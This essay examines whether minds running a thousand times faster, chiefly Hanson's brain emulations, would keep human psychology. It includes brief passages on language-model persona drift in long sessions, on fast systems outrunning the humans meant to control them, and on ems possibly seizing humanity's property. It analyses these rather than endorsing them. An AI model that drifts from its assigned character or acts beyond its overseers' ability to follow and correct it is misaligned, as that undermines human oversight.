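Ord thinks such a model is "something of a lower bound". The AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and presumably would when that helped more than greater efficiency. This is a good reason to expect more change than the model predicts. How much more depends on how hard it is to improve intelligence, and Ord says that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains to be done.

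Davidson and Houlden try to account for better minds by converting ability into numbers of workers. An AI that helps research as much as two copies of its predecessor counts as one doubling of the workforce. They estimate that when a company doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a better model, this is worth about two doublings. A thousandfold gain on their scale could therefore come from cleverer AIs with a less than thousandfold increase in their number.

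Converting ability into a number of copies works only for tasks that extra copies could eventually do. If a problem is beyond every copy, no number of them can replace one mind that can solve it. Vinge raised this doubt about a dog that thinks very fast, and putting ability and numbers on the same scale assumes the doubt is unfounded.

A thousandfold gain is also less dramatic on their scale than it sounds. It takes about ten software doublings, or two and a half years at the recent pace of one every three months. Since they attribute half of AI progress to software, that equals about fifteen months of overall progress.

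They do expect a difference in quality after a larger gain. Six years of progress would multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) by about a million. They cite an estimate that a company might go from 30,000 AI researchers at 30 times human speed to 30 million at 120 times. Each would also surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. This extra ability would come from training better models, not from giving the old ones more time to think. The size of the gap is a guess based on how researchers rank within their profession.

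Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system stops making them. That system is perfectly reliable at its task but may be no better at anything else. Unlimited efficiency might also leave AIs weak at some kinds of work. Much recent progress has come from training them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and more computing power wouldn't necessarily make them good at work that can't be checked this way.

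## The case that human minds would carry on at high speed

Models of automated AI research usually hold the minds fixed and vary only their number. Robin Hanson has done much the same with human minds, in far more detail. He supposes that people will one day run as software at about a thousand times normal speed, asks how they would live, and expects them to stay recognisably human.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

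The argument goes back to *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), which supposes that computers become powerful enough for a human-level mind before anyone knows how to program one. In this scenario, researchers do learn how each small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell, responds to signals from its neighbours. They take a brain apart, record every unit and connection, and build a computer model of the whole. If the model of each unit is good enough, the computer acts as that person would. Hanson later explained to Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that programmers who don't know how an old program works can still run it on a new computer by writing an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one.

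Because of the same ignorance, no one can improve the copy very much. An upload, the essay's word for such a mind, therefore keeps the motives, abilities and needs of the person it came from. Hanson thought an upload with no connection to the world would probably go crazy or attempt suicide, so he gave his uploads bodies and surroundings. In one example, an upload at 260 times human speed has a body seven millimetres tall, with a 16-watt brain that makes it glow "like Tinkerbell". It might live among tiny familiar trees, under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day. Hanson often deals with speed this way, changing the surroundings so that an unchanged mind can live in them.

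### Why a thousand times?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations, which he calls "ems", would typically run at about a thousand times human speed. The estimate depends on how much it costs to run them faster and how useful the extra speed is.

The book's chapter *Scales* considers how the cost of running an em depends on its speed. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest circuits switch about ten billion times faster. If working out whether a neuron fires takes 10,000 switching cycles, an em could run about a million times faster than a person. Below that limit, the cost should be roughly proportional to speed, because the brain does so much in parallel. An engineer who wants an em to think twice as fast can use twice as many processors, each handling half as many neurons. Expensive energy or cooling would lower the limit.

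If this is right, a thought costs about the same at any speed, so the choice of speed depends mostly on what ems use it for. One of their needs favors a higher speed and another a lower one.

Ems need careers long enough to make use of their training. Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month and that jobs change so much over a doubling that old training loses its value. At a thousand times human speed, a month lasts 83 subjective years, about one long career. But ems need to talk to one another without awkward pauses. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes 100 microseconds to go 15 kilometres and back, which feels to such an em like a tenth of a second. Hanson treats that delay as the limit for comfortable meetings.

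The table shows both effects. Hanson expects speeds to clump at a few standard levels, each about eight times faster than the last, and the first three rows follow that spacing.

| Speed relative to a human | How long a one-month doubling feels | Farthest comfortable meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 125 times | 10 years | 120 km |
| 1,000 times | 83 years | 15 km |
| 8,000 times | 670 years | 1.9 km |
| 1,000,000 times | 83,000 years | 15 m |

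At 125 times human speed, an em would have to retrain about every ten years. At 8,000 times, it couldn't talk easily across a city, and it would become too old to compete long before the economy doubled. The chapter *Variations* estimates that the typical speed is within a factor of four of a thousand times human speed, and suggests that it may slowly fall as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

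Hanson's figure of a thousand times human speed depends heavily on his estimate that the economy would double every month. He bases that estimate on two rough clues. Today's factories can produce machines equal to their own in about one to three months, and if the next era outpaces industry by the same factor by which industry outpaced farming, the economy would double every week to a month. If the economy doubled once a year instead, an em could fit the same 83-year career into one doubling at only 83 times human speed.

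The economist Bryan Caplan finds monthly doubling absurd. In ten criticisms of the book on Econlib (2016), he lists zoning, natural resources and location among hundreds of likely bottlenecks, and adds that slow biological humans would have to do anything ems were bad at. In a later exchange on his blog Bet On It, he says that even one in a million would be a generous estimate of its chances, supposing that ems exist. Hanson answers that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Those jumps show that growth can suddenly speed up, but they give little reason to expect a jump of this size. If Caplan is right, careers no longer give a reason to expect a thousandfold speedup in particular, but some ems could still run that fast for other reasons, and we would still need to ask what would happen to their minds.

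Hanson says the speed of ems should not increase economic growth much. He expects the em economy to grow quickly mainly because factories could make workers as fast as they make machines.

### Clans, bosses and retirement

Copying shapes this society at least as much as speed does. The 1994 essay describes a hypothetical uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. She, or any other lawyer who reasons this way, keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest she would accept. A large share of contract lawyers are then copies of one person. In the book, once about a thousand people have become ems competing for jobs, nearly all wages fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em.

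Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. The thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages, and everybody knows each clan by a single name, such as "John". Their members work perhaps twelve hours of every subjective day. They also make short-lived copies called spurs, which do most of the work. A spur often does one task for about an hour and then ends or retires. It costs a half or a third as much as an em that has to rest afterwards, but the em it was copied from learns nothing from the task.

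On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that fast minds are most valuable where one person must keep many things consistent or out-think a rival. A single very fast em might write every part of a large program, or fill the top thousand management jobs in a firm. The drawbacks are that it would do some work that suited it badly and would constantly switch between tasks. Junior managers would speed up temporarily to meet the boss, who might expect to inspect their emotions directly while hiding its own. Faster ems would tend to be richer and to win more arguments, so others would treat them as superior.

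Hanson believes that even an em that never falls ill becomes less flexible as it adapts to particular surroundings, and that within a few subjective centuries it can no longer compete with younger ones. It then retires to a slower speed, which costs very little. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains why the saving is limited. Halving an em's speed halves the computing it needs but not the memory that stores its mind, so slowing down stops being worthwhile once memory is the main cost. Hanson's middle estimate for that point is a ten-billionth of human speed, at which an em would have experienced about one year since the universe began.

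### How a thousand years fit into one or two

In an interview with Future Thinkers, Hanson said the whole age of em would last a year or two by the clock, which is 1,000 or 2,000 years to a typical em. He reaches a similar length on Overcoming Bias by estimating how long ems would have before AI of the ordinary kind overtook them:

1. At past rates, AI needed about three more centuries to reach human level, and the economy would double about twenty times in three centuries.
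2. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain.
3. At one doubling a month, those would take ten months, or 833 years at a thousand times human speed.
4. If half of the em economy's growth came simply from making more ems, AI would advance only half as far with each doubling. The age would last twenty months, or nearly 1,700 subjective years.

The three centuries now look far too long, because AI has advanced much faster since 2016. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who reviewed the book on his blog Slate Star Codex, doubted the order of events at the time. He pointed out that engineers built aircraft without copying how birds fly, and that researchers were still struggling to emulate a nematode worm. The scenario is therefore a poor forecast, but it can still help show what a thousandfold speedup would do to a human mind.

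No working em lives through the whole age. A mind that stays competitive for three subjective centuries finishes its career in less than four months of outside time, and younger minds replace it. The 1994 essay gave more weight to the problem of aging minds. It allowed that after a few hundred or a few thousand years uploads might "go crazy in some now unknown way", or might gradually stop learning, and suggested going back to copies saved before they reached that age. The society in Hanson's scenario has a thousand years of history, but human psychology only has to last through one very long career. That is much easier to believe than a single mind coping with a thousand years of its own memories, but it also means the scenario gives almost no reason to think such a mind would cope.

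Caplan has a different worry about so much history passing in so little time, which is that ems might seize humanity's property. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of doing so, the chance in one human year would be around 40 percent. That requires about a hundred generations a year. A thousand subjective years, at 25 years to a generation, would contain forty generations and give an 18 percent chance, which is still alarming. Hanson replied that he had offered humans a "reasonable hope" of being left alone, and no guarantee.

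### What stays human

Ems in Hanson's book fall in love, marry, follow religions, swear at work, tell stories and compete for status. He expects the most entrenched features of the mind to last longest, including those that support social life and those that people share with most mammals. He thinks ems are unlikely to lose any large human capacity completely, though they may well have less desire for art, sex or parenthood.

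Most of the change comes from choosing which people to copy. Lenders in the 1994 essay look for the few capable people with the "most extreme and pliable values", because their copies are the most likely to repay their loans. So the book's ems are as exceptional as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. They tend to be workaholics, and to be more intelligent, conscientious and agreeable, and less neurotic, than people today. Poverty moves their values towards those of farmers, who prized honour, order and hard work.

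Ems' attitudes to the self would change more. An em that dreaded the end of every short-lived copy would lose work to one that minded it no more than a person minds forgetting a drunken party. In his chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), Hanson predicts that ems will identify less with their individual personalities and more with their teams.

Hanson makes a strong case that human psychology would survive in individual minds, since nearly every em has a mind that some human being could have had. His case is much weaker for the ordinary mixture of human temperaments, because the em population consists of enormous numbers of copies of a few unusual people.

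### Why would nobody redesign them?

All this assumes that ems stay hard to redesign. If engineers could rebuild the mind at will, competition would favour whatever design worked best, and we would have little reason to expect that design to resemble a person. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end when people could make human-level AI cheaply or learned enough about the brain to modify it substantially.

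Hanson (2016) defends the assumption by comparing the brain to badly organised software. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, he imagines someone handing over dozens of decades-old financial programs only as object code, the form a machine runs, without the more readable version that programmers write. Extracting a general design for a financial system from them would be very hard, and he thinks a brain would be at least as difficult.

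Rafal Smigrodzki, the list member Hanson was answering, thought the comparison misleading. He argued that the brain consists of separate modules, noting that a few hundred electrodes could already move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and the spinal cord. He also argued that the brain organises itself by a few principles, so engineers would need to learn only those. Hanson replied that one example doesn't show that brains are more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows whether the principles are few. Artificial neural networks, which have short code and vast learned weights, have since lent some support to Smigrodzki's view. But growing a new mind from simple principles is a different task from editing one that has already grown, and Hanson's ems are copies of grown minds.

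Hanson connects this to ageing. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, he proposes that systems which adapt to particular contexts become more fragile and harder to adapt again. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that constant patching had made the operating system Linux more flexible, since it began on one kind of personal computer and now runs much of the internet. Hanson answered that such systems last because their basic architecture suits a stable problem, and that people usually start again when a problem needs a different architecture. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he still argued that large programs inevitably rot. In his scenario, this idea explains both why engineers can't rebuild an em and why an em eventually has to retire.

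The problem with this argument is that people can change things they don't understand. Breeders altered dogs enormously before anyone knew about genes. Hanson allows for this up to a point. His ems have about a thousand useful "tweaks", and the 1994 essay mentions experiments with drugs, or even torture, that could be rerun on the same mind from the same starting state. His argument therefore requires both that the brain is hard to understand and that trial and error would find little of value. On the second point, *Variations* says only that further tweaks would "perhaps" not add much. That is a weak defence when an experimenter could have thousands of identical subjects who think a thousand times faster than normal.

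### Robot-like people or altered ones?

Caplan asks why employers who can copy anyone wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. They could do this without altering the ems. Hanson often infers that ems will do something because people usually do it. Caplan thinks this reasoning fails when the people copied are so unusual, and that talk of ems' love lives and religion is silly. In another post on Econlib (2016), he estimated that at least 90 percent of the details in Hanson's book would then be wrong.

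Hanson did not answer this point directly in their exchange, but he came closest in an argument about slavery. Caplan suggested that because ems could not quit, owners could drive them with threats of pain, as fear of execution had driven Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson said that the best comparison was with the few hundred most productive people in the world today, and that threats of pain do not motivate them. He expected employers to want people like that for work that needs creativity, initiative or skill at persuading others.

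Hanson's ems are already workaholics, so the disagreement is only over whether the best workers also have full personal lives. Hanson expects ems to be married, religious and extraverted because such people are more productive on average today. That pattern is some evidence for his view, but it comes from workers who live for decades among family and colleagues, and it may not hold for the few people whom employers would copy a million times.

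Alexander thinks employers would go further and change the minds themselves. He points out that the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire. Stimulants sharpen concentration, and their main drawbacks, addiction and harm to the body, would matter little to a mind with no body and a saved backup. He also worries about wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, especially if employers control it. He expects ems to end up "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman", with no thoughts beyond their task.

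Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates what human habits do. He argued that even well-motivated workers get more done when they take breaks, and that a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a concentrating one misses. People who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to those who build relationships, and love and sex help people build them. These habits evolved because they were useful, so he expects employers to repair and adapt them before discarding them. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job, was the kind of person employers would copy largely unchanged.

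This is a good answer to the idea that employers would strip out most of the mind at once, but it is less convincing about small changes. As a reader commented under the post, an em that did the same work with 10 percent less processing could take over an entire industry through its copies, so even a minor improvement would pay for a lot of research. Spurs, which are short-lived copies, weaken the answer further, because a copy that lasts an hour hardly needs a break and has no time for office politics or marriage. Hanson expects such copies to do most of the work. Employers would still need a rested, sociable original to copy each morning, but they would have much less reason to leave the copies' minds unaltered.

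## The case that human psychology would not last

Pressure from employers is only one reason to doubt that human minds would stay human once they ran as software. A mind that could edit itself might redesign itself. Centuries of experience might erode its human character. Copying and joining minds might do away with separate individuals. A mind that ran far faster than everyone around it might lose its ties to them. Only the last of these four arguments depends on speed alone, though people often treat them as one.

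### Minds that can edit themselves

Greg Egan's 1998 novel *Diaspora* describes a future in which most people are software. These "citizens" live in polises, computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds or more. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky praised the originality of this future but complained that everyone in it is "still far too human". Each citizen has roughly human computing power and a roughly human cognitive architecture. He allowed that a novelist had little choice, because only a transhuman author could write transhuman characters.

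More throughput would remedy only the lack of computing power, so citizens who thought a thousand times faster would still have human minds. The complaint is therefore mostly about people who could rebuild their minds and don't. Yudkowsky thought there was "nothing holding the present-day world in place" and no fundamental barrier to changing humanity. For example, he regarded the need for painful experiences to grow up as a design flaw in the human mind that people could leave behind.

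That is a reason to expect change once people can edit minds and want to, but speed gives them neither the ability nor the wish. Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H*, a mailing-list message, expected the first upload to run at days or even years per second before anyone had improved how it worked. At a day per second, it would live through a century in about ten hours with its original design intact. He thought understanding the brain's lowest-level algorithms would be like looking for the spirit of a painting pixel by pixel. He planned to start with the connections between parts of the brain, which might be simpler, and to try retraining the visual cortex to picture neurons, making backups and operating on a duplicate.

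Changing a mind by trial and error on copies would require much less understanding, and Hanson's argument does not easily rule it out. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, suggests that a digital mind could delete the copies that got worse or stayed the same and keep the rest. Boredom and mental fatigue are obvious targets, because an upload could edit out their effects on the brain.

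Some changes do harm that takes years to appear, so the copies would need long trials. At a thousand times human speed, a ten-year trial would take less than four days. Speed therefore makes careful editing much more practical, but it does the same for reckless editing.

Edits to motives carry a particular danger. Sotala imagines an upload that escapes its grief for dead friends by deluding itself that they are still alive. It may then no longer want to be cured. A human supervisor who checked on it every morning might find that it had already lived with the delusion for more than two years.

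### Would a mind choose to keep its character?

A mind that is able to change itself doesn't thereby have a reason to. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who had free will but didn't choose to be evil, because he cared about people and an evil Gandhi would have hurt them. A mind that judges each proposed change by its present values will likewise tend to reject changes that would replace those values. Sotala adds that such a mind might try to prove formally that a change would not alter its goals.

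This argument gives good reason to think a mind would keep its deepest values, but little reason to think it would keep much else. Gandhi's concern for others gives him no reason to keep getting tired or forgetting most of what he reads. He could do more good without those limits, so his values might even give him a reason to remove them. The argument also applies better to an AI with clearly stated goals than to a person, because people want conflicting things and some badly want to change what they want.

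Competition weakens the defence further. Suppose that 99 out of 100 minds refuse all edits, and the other accepts one that lets its line grow 10 percent more than the others in each round of copying. Its descendants will outnumber all the rest after 49 rounds, even if the others never accept an edit.

Yudkowsky criticised the politics of *Diaspora* on similar grounds. Egan's polises live in peace because everyone is free, immortal and rich, but a single aggressor is enough to start a war. In Yudkowsky's own preferred future, a single friendly AI acts as an operating system for the solar system and prevents coercion, so anyone who wants to remain an ordinary human on Earth can. Even he could imagine unmodified human minds lasting, as long as something protected them from rivals.

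### Centuries of experience

A mind that never edits itself still changes, because it learns and forgets. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, suggests that people, organisations and programs each have a "change budget", the amount of change they can absorb without losing their identity. The amount of change uses up this budget, however long the change takes. A transformation that would be acceptable if gradual may be destructive if it happens at once. Sandberg concludes that faster information processing strains the budget, because changes accumulate sooner.

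Psychological changes accumulate sooner only in calendar time. A mind running at a thousand times human speed doesn't learn more per subjective year than anyone else, so its first thousand years would seem as gradual to it as to somebody who lived them at the normal rate. Its human friends would see the whole change happen within a year. Any damage comes from the length of the life, but speed brings it forward and leaves other people less time to notice.

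*Dragon Ball Z*, a Japanese cartoon, has a room where two people can live for a year while one day passes outside. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* uses the room as a thought experiment about fast minds and concludes that it would be a terrible place to work. Researchers inside would age a year, and they couldn't replace a broken laptop or ask anyone outside a question. They could also waste months on a mistake an outsider would have spotted.

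An emulation would avoid most of this. It could use the internet, although at 365 times human speed a page that loads in one second would seem to take about six minutes. While it waited, it could switch to other work or slow itself down. It also wouldn't age, so it could earn a dozen doctorates without losing its best decades.

Those are good reasons to think that speed would be useful and that a fast mind needn't be lonely. But freedom from ageing makes accumulated experience a bigger problem, because death now limits how much any human mind has to absorb.

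Forgetting might help a human mind last. People lose most of their memories and remain recognisably themselves, so a mind with ordinary human memory might never hold a thousand years of memories at once. By the end of that time, it might remember its first century about as well as adults remember infancy. Nobody knows whether an emulated memory would keep forgetting in this orderly way or eventually fill up and fail.

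### Long isolation and long lives

In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days sealed in a mock spacecraft in Moscow, and Basner and colleagues (2014) tested them every week. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93 percent of the weeks, while two showed neither disturbed behaviour nor distress. People evidently differ a great deal in how well they cope with isolation, which helps Robin Hanson's case that an emulation society would copy unusually hardy people. But a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 520 days in about twelve and a half hours. The crew were also volunteers who had been screened and knew when they would get out.

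Studies of personality cover much longer periods. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) combined 152 long-term studies to measure how well people keep their rank relative to one another on traits such as sociability. Over roughly seven years, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood and rose to about 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70, where 1 would mean that nobody's rank had changed. Harris and colleagues (2016) compared the traits of 174 Scots at 14 and 77 and found no significant correlation. This may be partly because teachers rated them at 14, while the participants and people who knew them provided the ratings at 77.

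How this extends to a thousand years depends on why people change. If small changes accumulate, a correlation of 0.74 over seven years falls to about 0.1 after fifty years and to practically nothing after two hundred. If people instead keep returning to a lasting core, perhaps one largely set by their genes, the correlation could level off. Human lives are too short to show which would happen over a millennium, and an emulation might avoid any change caused by an ageing brain.

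Even the first possibility is less damaging to human psychology than it sounds, because a man of 77 who has nothing in common with himself at 14 still has a human personality. The studies make it plausible that a very long-lived mind would become a different person, but they don't suggest that it would stop being a person.

### Drift in language models

Researchers can study how character changes much faster in language models. Developers train a model to behave in a particular way, usually as a helpful assistant, and researchers can measure how far it departs from that behavior during a long conversation.

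*The Assistant Axis* (2026) locates a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the assistant character from other characters. The experiments used a hundred conversations of up to 15 turns on each of several subjects, with one AI playing the user. In conversations about coding or writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. They moved much further from it in conversations about a user's emotional problems or about whether AIs are self-aware. The subject therefore made a large difference even between conversations of similar length.

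Coding is less safe over longer periods, because a model's character can drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers 23 models from 10 organisations in long programming sessions, including tests that ran to 1,500 steps. Some models drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one hardly drifted. The changes were mostly in the models' tone and how they presented themselves. Condensing the record of a session, which developers do to save space, didn't reliably undo the drift, but a single intervention that re-anchored the character largely did.

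"Drift" can also mean a return to a model's default behaviour rather than a move away from it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) is about models that a user has told to play a role. It cites 2024 work in which models significantly departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and other work in which models stopped following a user's constraints and went back to their default behaviour. A model can drop an assigned role without losing its own character, so these results are weak evidence that a mind's own character wears away.

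Something similar may happen when models talk only to one another. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the view that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whichever mode its training reinforced most. If so, long isolation could bring out a mind's strongest existing habits. A human mind might become more set in its ways, which fits Hanson's expectation that old emulations grow inflexible.

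A language model is only loosely comparable to an emulated brain. A model's learned weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so a new conversation starts with the original character, whereas experience would permanently alter an emulated brain. Training also adds a model's assistant character fairly late, on top of everything it learned from human writing, while human character develops with the brain and depends on drives far older than any individual. The results are still relevant to speed, because faster chips would produce the same conversation sooner and the model would have drifted just as far by the end, as Sandberg's idea of a change budget would predict.

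### Copies that act as one

Copying a mind does not require running it faster. Hanson already expects short-lived copies to care very little about their own end, and Sotala suggests that a group of copies with this attitude could become a "superorganism" whose members make large sacrifices for the whole. Copies with a single shared purpose would avoid a problem of ordinary large groups, where each member's effort makes so little difference that each does better by leaving the work to others.

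Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* argues that competition would favour groups of this kind. Their unity might help solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, but it might also let them override human values.

Some people, such as soldiers, are already willing to die for a group. Selection among copies could make this trait more common without anyone editing a mind, but it would require both copying and competition. Sotala allows that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now, and copies of one selfish person could easily quarrel once they had separate jobs and memories.

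Sotala also describes a more radical possibility, in which minds share skills as self-contained modules. A whole population could keep nearly all its skills in a few of these modules, and its members could learn very little individually. They would then have hardly any of the human experience of slowly becoming good at something. Sharing skills this way would require separating a skill from the rest of the brain that learned it, and nobody has shown that this is possible for complex human skills.

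### Joining minds together

Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, consider artificial connections between brains. A weak connection would be a better way to communicate, but a strong enough one might merge two people into a single mind, like split-brain surgery in reverse. They suggest the merging could begin with an "exocortex", an implant that works with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with one another. As the biological brain aged, the person's personality might gradually move onto the implant.

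*Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, a 2009 message to the Extropians' mailing list, gives a competitive reason for uploads to merge. It treats societies as systems for processing information, in which the fastest and most efficient ones win. Parts of a brain work well together because they share information quickly, so uploads would have an interest in linking their minds in the same way.

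This shows that some connection would be valuable, but not that more is always better. Companies don't have every employee listen to every meeting, and a direct link to another mind could spread its mistakes and obsessions as easily as its knowledge. Two adults' brains have also learned to represent the world differently, so one might not be able to interpret the other's signals. Recent copies of the same person could connect most easily, but would have the least to tell each other.

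The closest evidence comes from split-brain surgery, in which surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. Patients mostly kept their personalities and everyday habits, so human character can survive a large change in the brain's wiring. But the surgery separates two halves that developed together, and joining the brains of two strangers could have very different effects.

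If anything, speed would make merging harder, because joined minds would have to stay as close together as the parts of a single fast mind.

### Living beside slower people

Nobody would notice if everything sped up equally, so Sandberg is concerned with what happens when only some parties speed up. A difference in speed can do damage even if no minds are edited or copied.

Sotala points out that the slowest participant in any conversation sets the pace. Fast minds would therefore have a reason to deal mostly with one another, much as organisations already work around people who are slow to reply. He calculates that even a 10 percent advantage in speed gives a mind more than an extra month every year.

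At a thousand times human speed, a two-hour dinner with an old friend would take 83 subjective days. A fast mind could slow down for the evening, but colleagues who stayed fast would meanwhile get nearly three months ahead of it. Friendships with ordinary people would be possible but would require large sacrifices, and how many minds could make them would depend on how much competition they faced.

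Mars-500 gives a small hint of how such contact might feel. Messages between the crew and mission control had a simulated delay of up to several minutes, and Basner and colleagues found that the men reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as with one another. To a mind running at a thousand times human speed, a one-second pause would seem longer than most of those delays. The delay may not have caused the conflicts, though, since people in isolated crews often resent the outsiders who give them orders.

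The mismatch affects institutions as well. Sandberg describes government as a set of layers that change at different rates, with laws above the constitution, and policies, social norms and fashions above the laws. The slow layers can guide the fast ones only while they stay connected, and he distinguishes two ways the connection can fail. In a "cybernetic gap", the people in charge can't follow what a system is doing quickly enough to control it. In an "ethical gap", the system changes too fast for them to work out what its goals should be.

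His examples include empires, which cannot hold a province that can raise an army before the capital's troops arrive. If the troops take a week, a rebel province running at a thousand times human speed has the equivalent of 19 years to prepare. Stock exchanges have faced a milder form of this problem. Automated trades took seconds around 2000, but by 2010 some took less than 10 milliseconds. Exchanges now use automatic circuit breakers because no human could step in quickly enough. These breakers stop the kinds of trouble specified in advance but may let others through.

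Fast minds might also value the future differently. Sandberg argues that rapid change makes the distant future more uncertain and so encourages people to discount it. A bridge that takes five years to build would take 5,000 subjective years, and few humans have ever cared about a project that long. He adds that when people can do more with each hour, they lose more by wasting one, which can make them anxious and quick to switch tasks.

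The fast party also gains time to think. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, and about five between Islamabad and Delhi. A mind at a thousand times human speed would have three weeks to think in the first case and three and a half days in the second. But it still couldn't decide sensibly without enough information, which would arrive no sooner than before.

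None of Sandberg's historical cases involves a human mind that ran fast, so they are better evidence about institutions than about psychology. Sandberg notes that regulators can impose delays on trading, and governments might also limit the gap by setting speed limits for minds. If fast minds instead formed their own society, with friends and courts at the same speed, most of their social ties could survive, but they would lose their ties to everyone else.

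### Would it still be the same person?

A person whose mind has changed might still be the same person. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, supposes that engineers replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that behave exactly like the parts they remove. After a hundred months, none of his biological brain is left. It is hard to identify a month in which Dave died, so the final system seems to be Dave.

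The opposite conclusion looks just as natural if a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it. There are then two Daves, and most people would call the digital one a copy. If it is only a copy while the original is alive, destroying the original shouldn't turn it into Dave. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate before having one. He is fairly confident that they would survive gradual replacement. Philosophers are divided on the closely related question of whether a person would survive a teletransporter that rebuilt the body from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 31 percent accepted or leaned towards death.

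Chalmers extends his answer to minds that end up with a completely different cognitive architecture. If engineers overhaul a mind one component at a time, and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before, he thinks it is reasonable to say the original person survives.

The claim that Dave survives is less secure for gradual enhancement than for gradual replacement. During replacement, his behaviour stays exactly the same, so no differences build up. Enhancement changes him a little at every stage, and the last Dave may share almost nothing with the first. One could reply that survival comes in degrees, so that each version largely survives as the next but hardly at all as the hundredth. Chalmers finds that hard to accept when Dave's behaviour never changes, but it is much easier to accept when the changes add up.

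Speed makes little difference to Chalmers's test. He considers shortening the replacement from years to hours and then to minutes, and sees no difference in principle until large parts of the brain change at once. A fast mind that went through a thousand years of small changes in one calendar year would pass through as many stages as a slow mind that took the full thousand years. By this standard, a person could survive the loss of human psychology, so someone who cares only about surviving has less reason to worry about these four arguments than someone who hopes that future minds will still be human.

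## How much ability a thousandfold gain in throughput buys

Two people can agree that a mind now does a thousand times as much thinking but disagree about what it has gained, often because they are picturing different kinds of mind. One pictures a fixed mind, which keeps the same knowledge and methods and uses the extra throughput to think longer or make more attempts. The other pictures a mind that also learns from the extra thinking or redesigns itself.

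While a language model answers a question, its learned weights stay the same, and more computation only lets it reason for longer or try again. Training changes the weights, so the resulting model can do things the earlier one couldn't. The same chips can do either job, but a thousandfold gain in throughput may add much more ability when used for one than for the other.

### Power laws and logarithms

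Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI improve only ten times faster. If so, results grow as the fourth root of computation, and a thousandfold gain would multiply them by about 5.6. The table compares this with cases where returns are better.

| How results grow with computation | Results from 1,000 times the computation | Computation needed for 1,000 times the results |
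|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| As the square root | 32 times | 1 million times |
| As the fourth root | 5.6 times | 1 trillion times |

Logarithmic returns are worse than any of these in the long run. Each doubling of computation adds the same amount of ability, and a thousandfold gain is about ten doublings. If the mind's present ability equals forty such additions, ten more would raise it by a quarter.

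### When part of the job can't go faster

Amdahl's law limits a single fast mind as well as a crowd of copies if part of the job happens outside the mind. Suppose a research project takes a year, and 5 percent of that time goes on waiting for experiments and deliveries. At a thousand times the speed, the thinking takes about eight hours but the waiting still takes 18 days. The whole project goes

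1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 19.6

times faster. With only 1 percent waiting, it goes 91 times faster and takes four days. Most of the benefit comes from the first part of the speedup. With 5 percent waiting, a mind ten times as fast already finishes 6.9 times sooner, while going from a thousandfold to a millionfold speedup raises the total only from 19.6 to 20.

Those figures are for one project at a time. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* points out that an emulation could switch to other work while it waited. During the 18 days, a mind at a thousand times human speed could do the thinking for about fifty more projects of the same size. If the projects didn't all need the same telescope, its total output could therefore rise much more than twentyfold, even though each project would still take at least 18 days.

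The essay also argues that speed helps less as work becomes more concrete. If a company's programmers did a year's work in a day, somebody would still have to test their changes in the real world, review them and get them to customers.

### Chess with more search and with better programs

Chess offers the longest record of how ability grows with computing power, because the Elo rating system puts players on a single scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 percent of the points in games between them. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots computer chess ratings from the 1980s onwards. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power grew exponentially.

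Whether these returns look logarithmic depends on the scale. Suppose each doubling of search speed adds 50 rating points. A thousandfold gain then adds about 500, and the faster program scores 95 percent against an otherwise identical slower one. The rating grows logarithmically with speed, but the odds of winning follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.4, so a thousandfold gain makes them about 18 times better.

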